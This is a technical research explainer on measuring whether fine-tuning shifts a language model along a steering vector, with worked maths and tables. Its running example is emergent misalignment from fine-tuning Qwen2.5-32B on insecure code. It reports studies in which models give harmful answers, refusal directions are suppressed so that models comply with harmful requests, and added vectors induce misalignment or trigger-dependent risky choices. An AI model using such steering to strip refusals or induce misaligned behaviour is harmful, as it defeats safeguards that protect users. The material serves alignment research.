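# Measuring whether fine-tuning moves a model along a known steering vector

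## What it means for fine-tuning to move a model along a steering vector

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller and usually more specific set of examples. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training, by adding a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers often have both a steering vector for a behaviour, such as refusing requests or giving malicious advice, and a copy of the model that fine-tuning has pushed towards the same behaviour. They then want to know whether the weight changes from fine-tuning have the same effect as adding the vector to the activations.

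### The residual stream and the steering vector

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. Leaving normalisation aside, layer $\ell$ computes

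$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention output and $m_\ell$ the MLP output. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that comes up often below, it has 5,120 coordinates. Whatever enters the sum at one layer carries forward to all the later ones, which is why adding a vector in the middle of a model can change what comes out at the end.

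To build a steering vector, an experimenter collects examples $D^+$ that show a behaviour and examples $D^-$ that do not, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Steering then means replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ during generation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ steers away from the behaviour. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, traces the method to Activation Addition, which subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition, which averaged over many pairs. Both assume that a model encodes a concept as a direction, and that moving further along it strengthens the concept. Evidence for this assumption comes from adding the vector and seeing the behaviour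 change, since subtracting two averages always yields some vector.

### Weight updates and activation shifts

The base model is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning under study, whether or not somebody had already trained it to follow instructions. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W_{\text{FT}} = W + \Delta W$$

and $\Delta W$ is the weight update. Full fine-tuning trains every matrix and puts no restriction on $\Delta W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022, freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

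$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix and $r = 32$, $B$ and $A$ together have 327,680 numbers, compared with about 26 million in the full matrix.

The activation shift is the change fine-tuning causes in the residual stream, $\Delta h = h_{\text{FT}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$, measured at the same layer and on the same tokens in both models.

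A matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream adds $Wz$ on an input $z$ before fine-tuning, and $Wz + \Delta W z$ after. If the update $\Delta W = BA$ has rank one, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the extra term is $b$ multiplied by the number $a \cdot z$. Such an adapter can only move the stream along $b$, in either direction. If $a \cdot z$ is about the same on every token, the adapter adds nearly the same vector each time, so it acts as a steering vector.

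Training does not have to use all the directions that a higher rank allows. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and compared the vectors each adapter added on 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine close to one in absolute value, so each adapter was using a single direction although its rank allowed 64. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise recovers LoRA-trained behaviour with a single vector. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student model's activations drift during training towards the vector that steers its teacher.

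Saying that fine-tuning moved a model along $v$ is at best an approximation to what the new weights do, though it can be a very good one. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a small change to the activations entering an MLP with a small change to the MLP's weights. To first order, the two change the output through matching terms, except that a change to the MLP's last matrix has no counterpart when the steering happens before the MLP. Steering after the MLP accounts for that term, but another difference remains. Suppose a layer adds $F(x)$ to its input $x$. Training the output weights can rescale $F(x)$ without changing $x$, whereas a linear steering adapter placed after the addition has to rescale both together. A constant vector is more limited still.

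### Three claims that come apart

Saying that an update lies along $v$ can mean three things. The first is that, on the same text, the fine-tuned model's residual stream activations are further along $v$, on average, than the base model's. The second is that the weight update $\Delta W$ writes more strongly along $v$ than along other directions. The third is that the behaviour that training produced disappears when the component along $v$ is removed. Researchers test these claims by measuring the cosine between the mean activation shift and $v$, projecting the weight update onto $v$, training crosscoders on both models, and removing the direction from the fine-tuned model.

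Any one of the claims can hold while the other two fail, as an example with a two-dimensional residual stream shows. Let $v = (1, 0)$, and suppose the model shows the behaviour whenever its activation $h$ has a score $h_1 + 2h_2$ of at least 3. On the test prompts, the base model's activation is $(1, 0)$, which scores 1, so it does not show the behaviour. Adding $2v$ changes the activation to $(3, 0)$, which scores 3, so $v$ works as a steering vector. One matrix writes into this stream, and its input on the test prompts is $z = (0, 1)$. Here are three ways fine-tuning could change that matrix.

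In the *top-up* case, the update adds $z_2$ to the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. The behaviour appears only because the base model already had one point along $v$. Removing that point drops the score below the threshold.

In the dormant case, the update adds $2z_2$ to the second coordinate and $6z_1$ to the first. Most of the update, by size, is along $v$, but $z_1$ is zero on the test prompts, so the $6z_1$ term adds nothing there.

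In the relay case, the update adds $2z_2$ to the second coordinate and nothing to the first. A later layer, which fine-tuning did not change, adds three times the second coordinate to the first. In the base model the second coordinate is zero, so this layer has no effect. After fine-tuning, the layer turns the change in the second coordinate into a change along $v$.

| Fine-tune | Size of $\Delta W$ along $v$ | Final activation | Cosine of shift with $v$ | Score | Score with $v$ removed |
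|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Dormant | 6 | (1, 2) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Relay | 0 | (7, 2) | 0.95 | 11 | 4 |

All three fine-tunes produce the behaviour. Only the dormant one has weights that write along $v$, only the relay shows an activation shift along $v$, and only the top-up depends on $v$. The relay is the most likely to mislead, because its activation shift has a cosine of 0.95 with $v$ even though the behaviour still clears the threshold by one point when $v$ is removed.

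Full-sized models show similar splits. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in the weights of five instruction-tuned models, which then mostly complied with harmful requests. When they fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data, much of the refusal came back, and the weight updates overlapped with the suppressed direction much more than with random directions. But the edit was still almost entirely in place, so those two results don't show that training had rebuilt the old direction. Glass and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the recovered refusal no longer depends on that direction.

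### Turned up or newly built

Whether fine-tuning moves a model along $v$ matters because it bears on how training produced the behaviour. If adding $v$ to the base model already produces the behaviour, the mechanism that turns $v$ into behaviour existed before training, and fine-tuning may only have activated it more strongly. Fine-tuning may instead have built a new mechanism that happens to give the same answers. A monitor that tracks the component along $v$ will catch the first kind of change but could miss the second.

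Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tried to tell the two apart for a harmless behaviour: following evidence in the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised. They estimated a direction for this behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On 137 test items, the starting model followed the prompt 46.7% of the time and the DPO model 75.9%. Adding the direction to the starting model, at a strength that passed their checks for side effects, raised its rate to 56.9%, a gain 35% as large as DPO's. Subtracting the same direction from the DPO model removed most of its gain.

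So part of what DPO achieved was available before training. The other 65% is harder to interpret. Adding a constant vector is a crude intervention, and it may use the model's existing computation less effectively than trained weights do. Training may also have added new computation. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that finding a stable direction does not rule out new computation along axes they did not measure.

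Arguments of this kind tend to assume that a steering vector can amplify features the network already has but cannot create new ones, an assumption that *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) makes explicit. Even if this is true, fine-tuning could build a new circuit that activates an existing direction, since a fine-tuned model may write along $v$ on some inputs and not on others. But conditional behaviour does not prove that training built such a circuit. Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector that was always added at the last token, and the model then took risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the model's existing attention made the behaviour depend on the trigger.

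A poor match with $v$ also doesn't prove that fine-tuning created a new mechanism, because a fine-tune can act exactly like a steering vector other than the one the experimenter built. In another of their tasks, Wang and colleagues trained vectors that made a meaningless codename behave like a particular numerical function. The obvious contrastive vector, activations on the real function minus activations on the codename, also worked when they added it in early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and those from different random seeds had low cosine similarity with each other.

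### The running example: insecure code and Qwen2.5-32B

Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on code with undisclosed security holes can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other groups then found directions in activation space that are associated with this behavior and can induce it. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (July 2026), Drake and Eberstadt asked whether a model's movement along such a direction depends on how it is fine-tuned.

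They trained two checkpoints of Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained and instruction-tuned ("instruct"), each with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The training data were 6,000 insecure-code completions from Betley and colleagues, which answer ordinary programming requests with code that contains flaws such as SQL injection, without any comment that reveals the flaw. As a control, they trained the same checkpoints on 6,000 secure completions of the same kind. The LoRA runs used rank 32 on all linear layers. Both methods used one pass over the data and the same prompt template, but different learning rates.

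The steering vector, called the persona direction, is the mean residual-stream activation in the late layers on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned answers. The answers came from LoRA-tuned models that had already become misaligned.

They measured behaviour by sampling at least 800 answers per model to eight open-ended questions, none about code. A second language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 on alignment. The percentages are shares of all sampled answers, so incoherent answers lower the rate.

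| Checkpoint | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from secure code, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | LoRA | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Pretrained | LoRA | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

On the instruct checkpoint, LoRA produced ten times as many misaligned answers as full fine-tuning did from the same examples. Models trained on code often answer in code unprompted, which could hide misalignment that prose would reveal. Drake and Eberstadt checked for this by varying the learning rate and the number of passes. Among coherent prose answers from the fully fine-tuned models, misalignment never exceeded 1.6%. With LoRA, misalignment fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and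 1.3% at rank 64, with one training run at each rank. The table gives 3.41% for rank 32 instead of 5.1%, which indicates how imprecise rates this low are.

This design suits the question well because both methods start from the same weights and use the same data, but LoRA produces the behaviour and the other method hardly does. The secure-code runs show the effect of training on code, whether or not the code is flawed. A measure of movement along the persona direction should therefore separate the insecure-code LoRA models from all the others.

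Drake and Eberstadt's paper is a preprint about one model family. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning held over four training seeds, but several of the later experiments used only one. Full fine-tuning also doesn't protect against emergent misalignment in general. The same Qwen checkpoint gave about 22% misaligned answers after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. They also tested the dependence claim on a different model from the one they used for the other two claims. The fully fine-tuned insecure-code model had almost no misbehaviour to remove, so they removed the persona direction from a model trained on the medical data. They report no such test for the insecure-code LoRA model.

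## Choosing the steering vector and checking that it is stable

Every test of movement along $v$ relies on $v$, so a flaw in the vector affects every result. The formula for $v$ doesn't specify which model supplies the activations, which examples to contrast, which layer and token positions to read, or whether to subtract averages or train a classifier. Two careful experimenters can choose differently and get vectors that both steer the behaviour but have low cosine similarity.

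### Which model supplies the activations

The base model is the natural source for the steering vector because a vector extracted from it cannot contain anything that fine-tuning added. However, the experimenter needs examples of the behaviour, and the base model often does not show it.

Prompting usually solves this problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) had two instruction-tuned models answer the same users under two system prompts, one telling the model to report a past failure truthfully and the other to deflect. Base models, which have no instruction tuning, don't reliably follow system prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) instead described to them a character called Alex who intends harm, and asked what Alex would do in a given situation.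 A judge model scored the continuations, and the paper kept only coherent ones that showed the intended trait. An experimenter can also run the base model on answers that another model wrote.

The fine-tuned model shows the behaviour unprompted, but a steering vector taken from it contains part of the change the test is supposed to detect. A less serious problem is that examples can be scarce. One of Drake and Eberstadt's training runs gave a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to average.

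A compromise is to extract $v$ from a second model, trained on the same data with a different random seed. This model should also show the behaviour, but it is trained separately from the model under test.

### Contrast pairs, token position and layer

The two sides of a contrast should differ only in the behaviour, since any other average difference ends up in $v$. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions in which the two members of a pair differ only in the final answer token, such as "A" or "B". This gives tight control, but picking a letter is quite different from writing a harmful reply. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used system prompts that are identical except for a closing instruction, and had the model write full answers. Drake and Eberstadt sorted sampled answers by a judge's score. Their method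 stays closest to the behaviour of interest but gives the least control, because misaligned answers may also differ from aligned ones in topic or style.

The direction of a steering vector can depend heavily on the format of the prompts used to build it. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat with seven prompt types, which varied in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. Building $v$ in at least two formats is therefore worthwhile, since a fine-tune may align with only one of the resulting vectors.

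Token position accounts for part of this spread. At the last token of the question, the model is about to choose an answer, but at the answer token it is already predicting what comes next, which takes different computation. Averaging over all the answer tokens makes more sense for a behaviour that unfolds over a whole reply, and Drake and Eberstadt, Herbster and colleagues, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues do this.

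Even so, the behaviour may start before the answer tokens. Herbster and colleagues added an honesty vector to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct while a system prompt instructed it to deceive. Without steering, its answers scored 24 out of 100 for honesty. Adding the vector only to generated tokens raised the score to 38, but adding it to the prompt tokens as well raised it to 75. A fine-tune that changes how the model processes a question could likewise have much of its effect on the prompt-token activations. It is safest to record activations on both prompt and answer tokens, and to compare each shift with a $v$ taken from the same kind of position.

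The best way to choose the layer is to find where adding $v$ to the base model changes behaviour most without ruining the text it generates. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama and found that honesty steering worked best around layer 26 and compassion steering around layer 29. Steering worked poorly in the earliest and latest layers. The separation between the two classes is a weaker guide, because honest and dishonest activations separated best near layer 32 and stayed well separated in deep layers, where steering had little effect. The layer also has to come after at least some of the fine-tuned weights, because an update at layer 40 cannot change the activations at layer 26.

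Drake and Eberstadt used late layers because movement along the persona direction, which rose only in the insecure-code models, was concentrated there. Picking the layers where the effect under test is largest tends to exaggerate it. Choosing the layer from steering experiments on the base model, before measuring the fine-tuned one, avoids this problem.

### Subtracting averages or training a classifier

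The main alternative to subtracting averages is logistic regression, which learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out high on examples with the behaviour and low on the rest. The steering vector is then $w$, rescaled to a suitable length.

Herbster and colleagues computed both vectors at every layer, for two traits in two models, and averaged the cosines between them.

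| Model | Trait | Mean cosine, averages against logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Compassion | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Honesty | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Honesty | 0.80 |

They attribute the last row to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen. The difference of averages depends only on the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression fits the boundary that classifies best, and when the groups overlap, a direction that differs from the line between the centres can classify better.

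They suggest that regression may be preferable in such hard cases. There is still a good argument for using averages to measure a fine-tune. Herbster and colleagues had 50 training scenarios per trait, so about 100 activations in a space with thousands of coordinates. With so few points, many boundaries classify the training examples perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one the regression picks. A difference of averages has no such setting. It also changes in a simple way when the model changes, which makes circularity easier to trace. Computing a second vector with logistic regression is still an easy check. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.80, as they do for honesty in Qwen, the choice of method alone can noticeably change the result.

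### How well single pairs agree with the average

An average can hide the fact that its parts point in different directions. Where the examples come in pairs, with activations $h(x_i^+)$ and $h(x_i^-)$, each pair gives its own difference, and the agreement check is the mean cosine between these differences and $v$:

$$d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-), \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

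Braun computed $A$ from 250 pairs for each of the 36 behaviours and then steered on 500 separate questions. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering made the intended answer less likely. This happened on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. The groups' separation along $v$ predicted the same outcomes.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. They concern whether $v$ steers the model, not whether fine-tuning will move the model along $v$. But if the pairs give different directions, $v$ mixes many of them, and a shift along it is hard to interpret.

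The chance level for $A$ is above zero because every $d_i$ is part of the average it is compared with. If the $n$ differences are pure noise of equal length in a space with many dimensions, each has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their mean, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.20 for 25. Computing $v$ from one half of the pairs and $A$ from the other half removes this bias.

Agreement also gives a rough idea of how many pairs are enough. Suppose each difference is a shared vector plus independent scatter, and a typical difference has cosine $c$ with the shared vector. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the squared length of the scatter by $n$, so two vectors computed from separate sets of $n$ pairs should have a cosine of about

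$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(1/c^2 - 1\right)/n}$$

| Cosine $c$ of a single pair | Two vectors from 50 pairs each | Two vectors from 250 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Braun's measurements fit this pattern. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95. The more steerable behaviours, which also had higher agreement, reached these values with fewer pairs. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so these figures somewhat overstate how similar vectors from two independent samples would be.

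The prompt format can also produce high agreement. When Braun put an instruction before each question and left out the answer, vectors built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector on most behaviours. Those vectors steered no better than the rest. One possible reason is that the instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, regardless of how the model responds to it. Agreement scores are therefore most useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format.

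### Why a cosine should not be read against 1

The usual stability check is to split the examples into two random halves, compute a vector from each, and take the cosine $r$ between them. Because each vector uses only half the data, the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, is then used to estimate the reliability of a vector computed from all the examples. For example, a cosine of 0.96 gives an estimate of 0.98.

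Drake and Eberstadt report a reliability of about 0.98 over 20 random splits for each of their directions, although some are based on as few as 38 misaligned answers. Noise at this level hardly matters, because it would lower the cosine between $v$ and a perfectly measured vector in the same direction only from 1 to $\sqrt{0.98}$, or about 0.99.

Insecure-code directions estimated from LoRA models trained with different random seeds had cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. Resampling the answers of one model gave error ranges a few thousandths wide. Those ranges reflect only the variation among that model's answers, so they leave out the differences between models trained with different seeds.

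Drake and Eberstadt treat 0.75 to 0.84 as the ceiling when they compare directions from different training data. The same reasoning applies to a fine-tune. Suppose each seed's vector is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that seed, and the specific parts are unrelated. If vectors from two seeds have a cosine of 0.80, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.80}$, about 0.89, with the shared part. A fine-tune that moved the model exactly along the shared direction would therefore have a cosine of 0.89 with a $v$ from one seed. If it moved the model along its own seed's version of the direction, the cosine would be 0.80. Averaging unit-length vectors from four seeds to get $v$ would raise the 0.89 to 0.97.

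So a measured cosine of 0.72 is close to the maximum that such a $v$ allows. But the shift in the insecure-code LoRA model built on the instruct checkpoint has a cosine of 0.11 with the persona direction, which is small even relative to the maximum of 0.80.

A ceiling only applies to cosines computed the same way. The persona directions from the pretrained and instruct checkpoints have a cosine of about 0.80, but only 0.31 after whitening, which rescales activations so that all directions have equal variance. Drake and Eberstadt do not say which kind of cosine they used in their seed comparison, though they report it alongside whitened ones. Anyone who needs a ceiling for another measure should recompute it rather than reuse the figure of 0.75 to 0.84.

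Changing the training data changes the direction much more than changing the seed does. The whitened cosine between the insecure-code direction and one from bad medical advice was 0.27, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 when the code direction was re-estimated from each seed. Other pairs of datasets gave 0.03 to 0.12. A "misalignment direction" therefore needs to be identified by the dataset it came from, and a $v$ from medical advice would be a poor measure for a model trained on code.

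When $v$ comes from the base model, there is no fine-tuning seed to vary, so the equivalent check is to rebuild $v$ from new questions and another prompt format. Braun reports cosines as low as 0.07, which suggests that this ceiling can be very low.

### Whether the vector means the same thing in both models

Fine-tuning can change what a direction does as well as how far activations lie along it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They built a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. The truthfulness directions were very similar before and after training, and a vector from one model worked in the other. The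 refusal directions differed, and although a vector from the trained model worked in the pretrained one, using the pretrained model's vector in the trained model had little success.

One plausible explanation is that a pretrained model seldom refuses anything, so its contrast between harmful and harmless requests captures the topic more than refusal. A small shift along that vector would then be weak evidence about whether training had changed refusal. The transfer results are better evidence of what the vector represents than its name is.

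Directions can also drift a long way and still work. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training, although the humour vector had hardly any effect even at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished model after all its later training. To compare checkpoints whose activations differ in size, they set the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length $\mu$ in the model being steered:

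$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Successful steering shows that two vectors share a useful component, and their cosine measures how large it is. The evidence supports this weaker claim rather than Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that the same direction persists through training. Adding a vector whose cosine with the final direction is 0.3 moves the model along that direction by 30% of the vector's length, and at sufficient strength this component could produce the entire steering effect.

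In the running example, a classifier that used the pretrained model's activations ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time. The model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of text before fine-tuning, but it might do so without any tendency to write the misaligned kind. The transplant test is stronger evidence. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from an insecure-code LoRA model built on the pretrained checkpoint and added it to a model trained on secure code. The steered model gave 67 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 1 for a random direction of the same length and 3 with no steering. The effect is small, but this model was not trained on the insecure code.

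A direct way to check whether the vector is stable under fine-tuning is to run the same text through the base and fine-tuned models, extract $v_{\text{base}}$ and $v_{\text{FT}}$, and steer each model with both vectors. If the cosine between them is well below the cosine between vectors extracted from split halves of the data, or if one of them steers only the model it came from, then "movement along $v$" could refer to either vector, and the results for both need reporting.

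### When the vector already contains the result

The simplest form of circular extraction uses the fine-tuned model's activations as positive examples and the base model's activations on the same text as negative examples. The steering vector, which is the difference between the two averages, is then the mean activation shift, so its cosine similarity with that shift is 1 whatever the fine-tuning did.

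Taking both sides of the contrast from the fine-tuned model reduces the problem without removing it. If $\overline{\Delta h}^{+}$ is the mean shift on text with the behaviour and $\overline{\Delta h}^{-}$ the mean shift on text without it, the definition of the shift gives

$$v_{\text{FT}} = v_{\text{base}} + \left(\overline{\Delta h}^{+} - \overline{\Delta h}^{-}\right)$$

A shift cancels if it is the same on all text, but training that produced the behaviour would probably cause a larger shift on text with the behaviour, and that difference stays in the vector.

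Suppose $v_{\text{base}}$ has length 10, and fine-tuning pushes activations only along a direction $b$ at right angles to it, by 8 units on misaligned text and 2 on aligned text. The shift has a cosine of 0 with $v_{\text{base}}$. But $v_{\text{FT}}$ is $v_{\text{base}}$ plus 6 units of $b$, so its cosine with the shift is $6/\sqrt{136}$, or 0.51. An experimenter who used $v_{\text{FT}}$ would report substantial movement along "the misalignment direction", even though the model had not moved along the direction that existed before training.

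The running example partly has this problem, as Drake and Eberstadt point out. They took the persona direction from the insecure-code LoRA models, so for those models the vector and the shift are computed from the same checkpoint. They did not use the secure-code or fully fine-tuned models to build it. In the main comparison, the two insecure-code LoRA models have cosines of 0.11 and 0.15 with the persona direction, and all the others are near zero or negative. Circularity could therefore have inflated the only clearly positive results.

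Some evidence suggests that the effect is not just an artefact. Over five training seeds, the insecure-code LoRA models moved along the persona direction by an average of 8.6 units from the pretrained checkpoint and 7.9 from the instruct checkpoint, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for secure code. If the direction used for all five seeds came from only one of them, this would be good evidence that the movement is real, but Drake and Eberstadt do not say which seeds it came from. Circularity also cannot explain why the fully fine-tuned models moved in the opposite direction, since the vector came from different models.

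A cleaner test would measure each LoRA model against a vector from another seed. Vectors from different seeds have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, so if the instruct model's cosine of 0.11 comes from a direction the seeds share, it should stay between about 0.09 and 0.11. If it comes only from what that one training run added, it should fall to about zero.

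## Comparing the mean activation shift with the steering vector

Once $v$ is fixed, the simplest test is to run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, average the difference between their activations, and compare that average with $v$. This requires only forward passes. It also works when the behaviour is hard to see in the model's answers, as with the insecure-code models that reply in code, because the activations come from prewritten text.

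### Computing the mean shift

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, computed the mean shift in two stages of averaging, as follows.

1. Tokenise each probe text $x_i$ once, run the identical tokens through both models, and record the residual stream at every layer $\ell$ and position $t$.
2. Subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's to get the shift $\Delta h_{\ell,t}(x_i)$ at each position.
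3. Average over the chosen positions $T_i$ within each text, then over the $N$ texts:

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} \Delta h_{\ell,t}(x_i)$$

The comparison with the steering vector from the same layer then gives two numbers, the cosine $c_\ell$ and the signed projection $p_\ell$:

$$c_\ell = \frac{m_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert m_\ell \rVert \, \lVert v_\ell \rVert}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{m_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

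The projection is the distance the model moved along $v$, in the units of the residual stream. Dividing it by the total distance $\lVert m_\ell \rVert$ gives the cosine.

Both models have to process identical tokens because activations depend on the text as well as the weights. If each model wrote its own answer and the fine-tuned one wrote something malicious, the activations would differ partly because the answers differed. To measure the shift on answer tokens, the experimenter should give both models the same prewritten answer.

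Averaging within each text first, then across texts, gives every text equal weight. Suppose a 10-token text shifts by +1 along $v$ at every position and a 990-token text shifts by −1. Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives −0.98, which almost entirely reflects the long text, whereas the two-stage average is zero.

Averaging over too few texts biases the cosine towards zero, because the remaining random variation between texts adds length to $m_\ell$ in directions unrelated to $v$. Suppose the true mean shift has length 80 and the shifts for individual texts typically lie a distance of 150 from it. With 10 texts, the remaining variation adds $150^2/10 = 2{,}250$ to a squared length of 6,400, which lowers the cosine by about 14%. With 100 texts, the reduction is under 2%.

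The residual stream is a running sum, so $m_\ell$ includes the changes from all earlier layers. The difference $m_{\ell+1} - m_\ell$ isolates the change in what layer $\ell$ adds, so plotting its projection onto $v$ shows which layers add the movement. Training may not have altered those layers themselves. In the relay case from the first section, an unchanged layer produced the movement along $v$ because its input had changed.

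### Choosing the probe text

Probe text can resemble the training data, elicit the behaviour, or be unrelated to both. The choice matters because fine-tuning may shift activations on some inputs but not others.

Measuring the activation shift on neutral text captures whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of pretraining text through 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their starting checkpoints. They averaged the activation shift at the middle layer separately for each of the first five token positions. Adding a scaled-up average to a fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text that resembled its training data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

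Much of the recovered shift reflected the topic of the training data. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, which also causes emergent misalignment, the words most strongly associated with the shift included "stocks" and "investments". Such a shift could have a low cosine with a misalignment direction because most of its length comes from the finance topic. The method also depends on narrow training data. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no detectable trace, so for a model trained on varied data, a cosine near zero on neutral text is weak evidence that fine-tuning didn't move it along the steering vector.

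Measuring the shift on text that resembles the training data should reveal changes that only appear on such inputs. Cao and colleagues computed the mean activation shift between Qwen3.5-27B and a LoRA-tuned copy on the 6,000 programming requests from the insecure-code dataset, with the answers removed. They then added three times this shift to the original model's activations. The steered model gave more harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, so a shift computed on coding requests had effects well outside coding.

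Adding the mean shift back to the base model is a useful check alongside the cosine. If the shift doesn't reproduce the behaviour, its cosine with $v$ is unlikely to explain the behaviour. The test needs a random vector of the same length as a control, because earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that random vectors can also weaken refusal. Both benchmarks Cao and colleagues use consist of harmful requests, so weaker refusal alone would raise the scores.

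In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give the clearest evidence that probe text matters. They studied models that switch to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question when the user hints at it, for example with "I think the answer is B." They used multiple-choice questions without hints to compute the shift that supervised fine-tuning had caused at the answer position in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then added this shift to the pretrained model and tested it on 120 other prompts that contained hints.

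| Vector added to the pretrained model | Chose the hinted wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Random direction | 18% |
| Shift measured on multiple-choice questions | 87% |
| Shift measured on generic prompts | 28% |

The fine-tuned model itself chose the hinted answer 78% of the time. The two shifts in the table come from the same pair of models and have a cosine similarity of about 0.70, but only the shift from multiple-choice questions reproduces the behaviour. An experimenter who used the multiple-choice shift as $v$ and measured the fine-tune on generic prompts would find a cosine of about 0.70 and could wrongly infer that the generic shift explains most of the effect.

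The best default is therefore text on which the behaviour appears, with the other two kinds as comparisons. For emergent misalignment, that text is open-ended questions with the same prewritten answers for both models. A shift that appears on all three kinds of text is more like a constant steering vector, while one that appears only on coding requests may be specific to the coding task.

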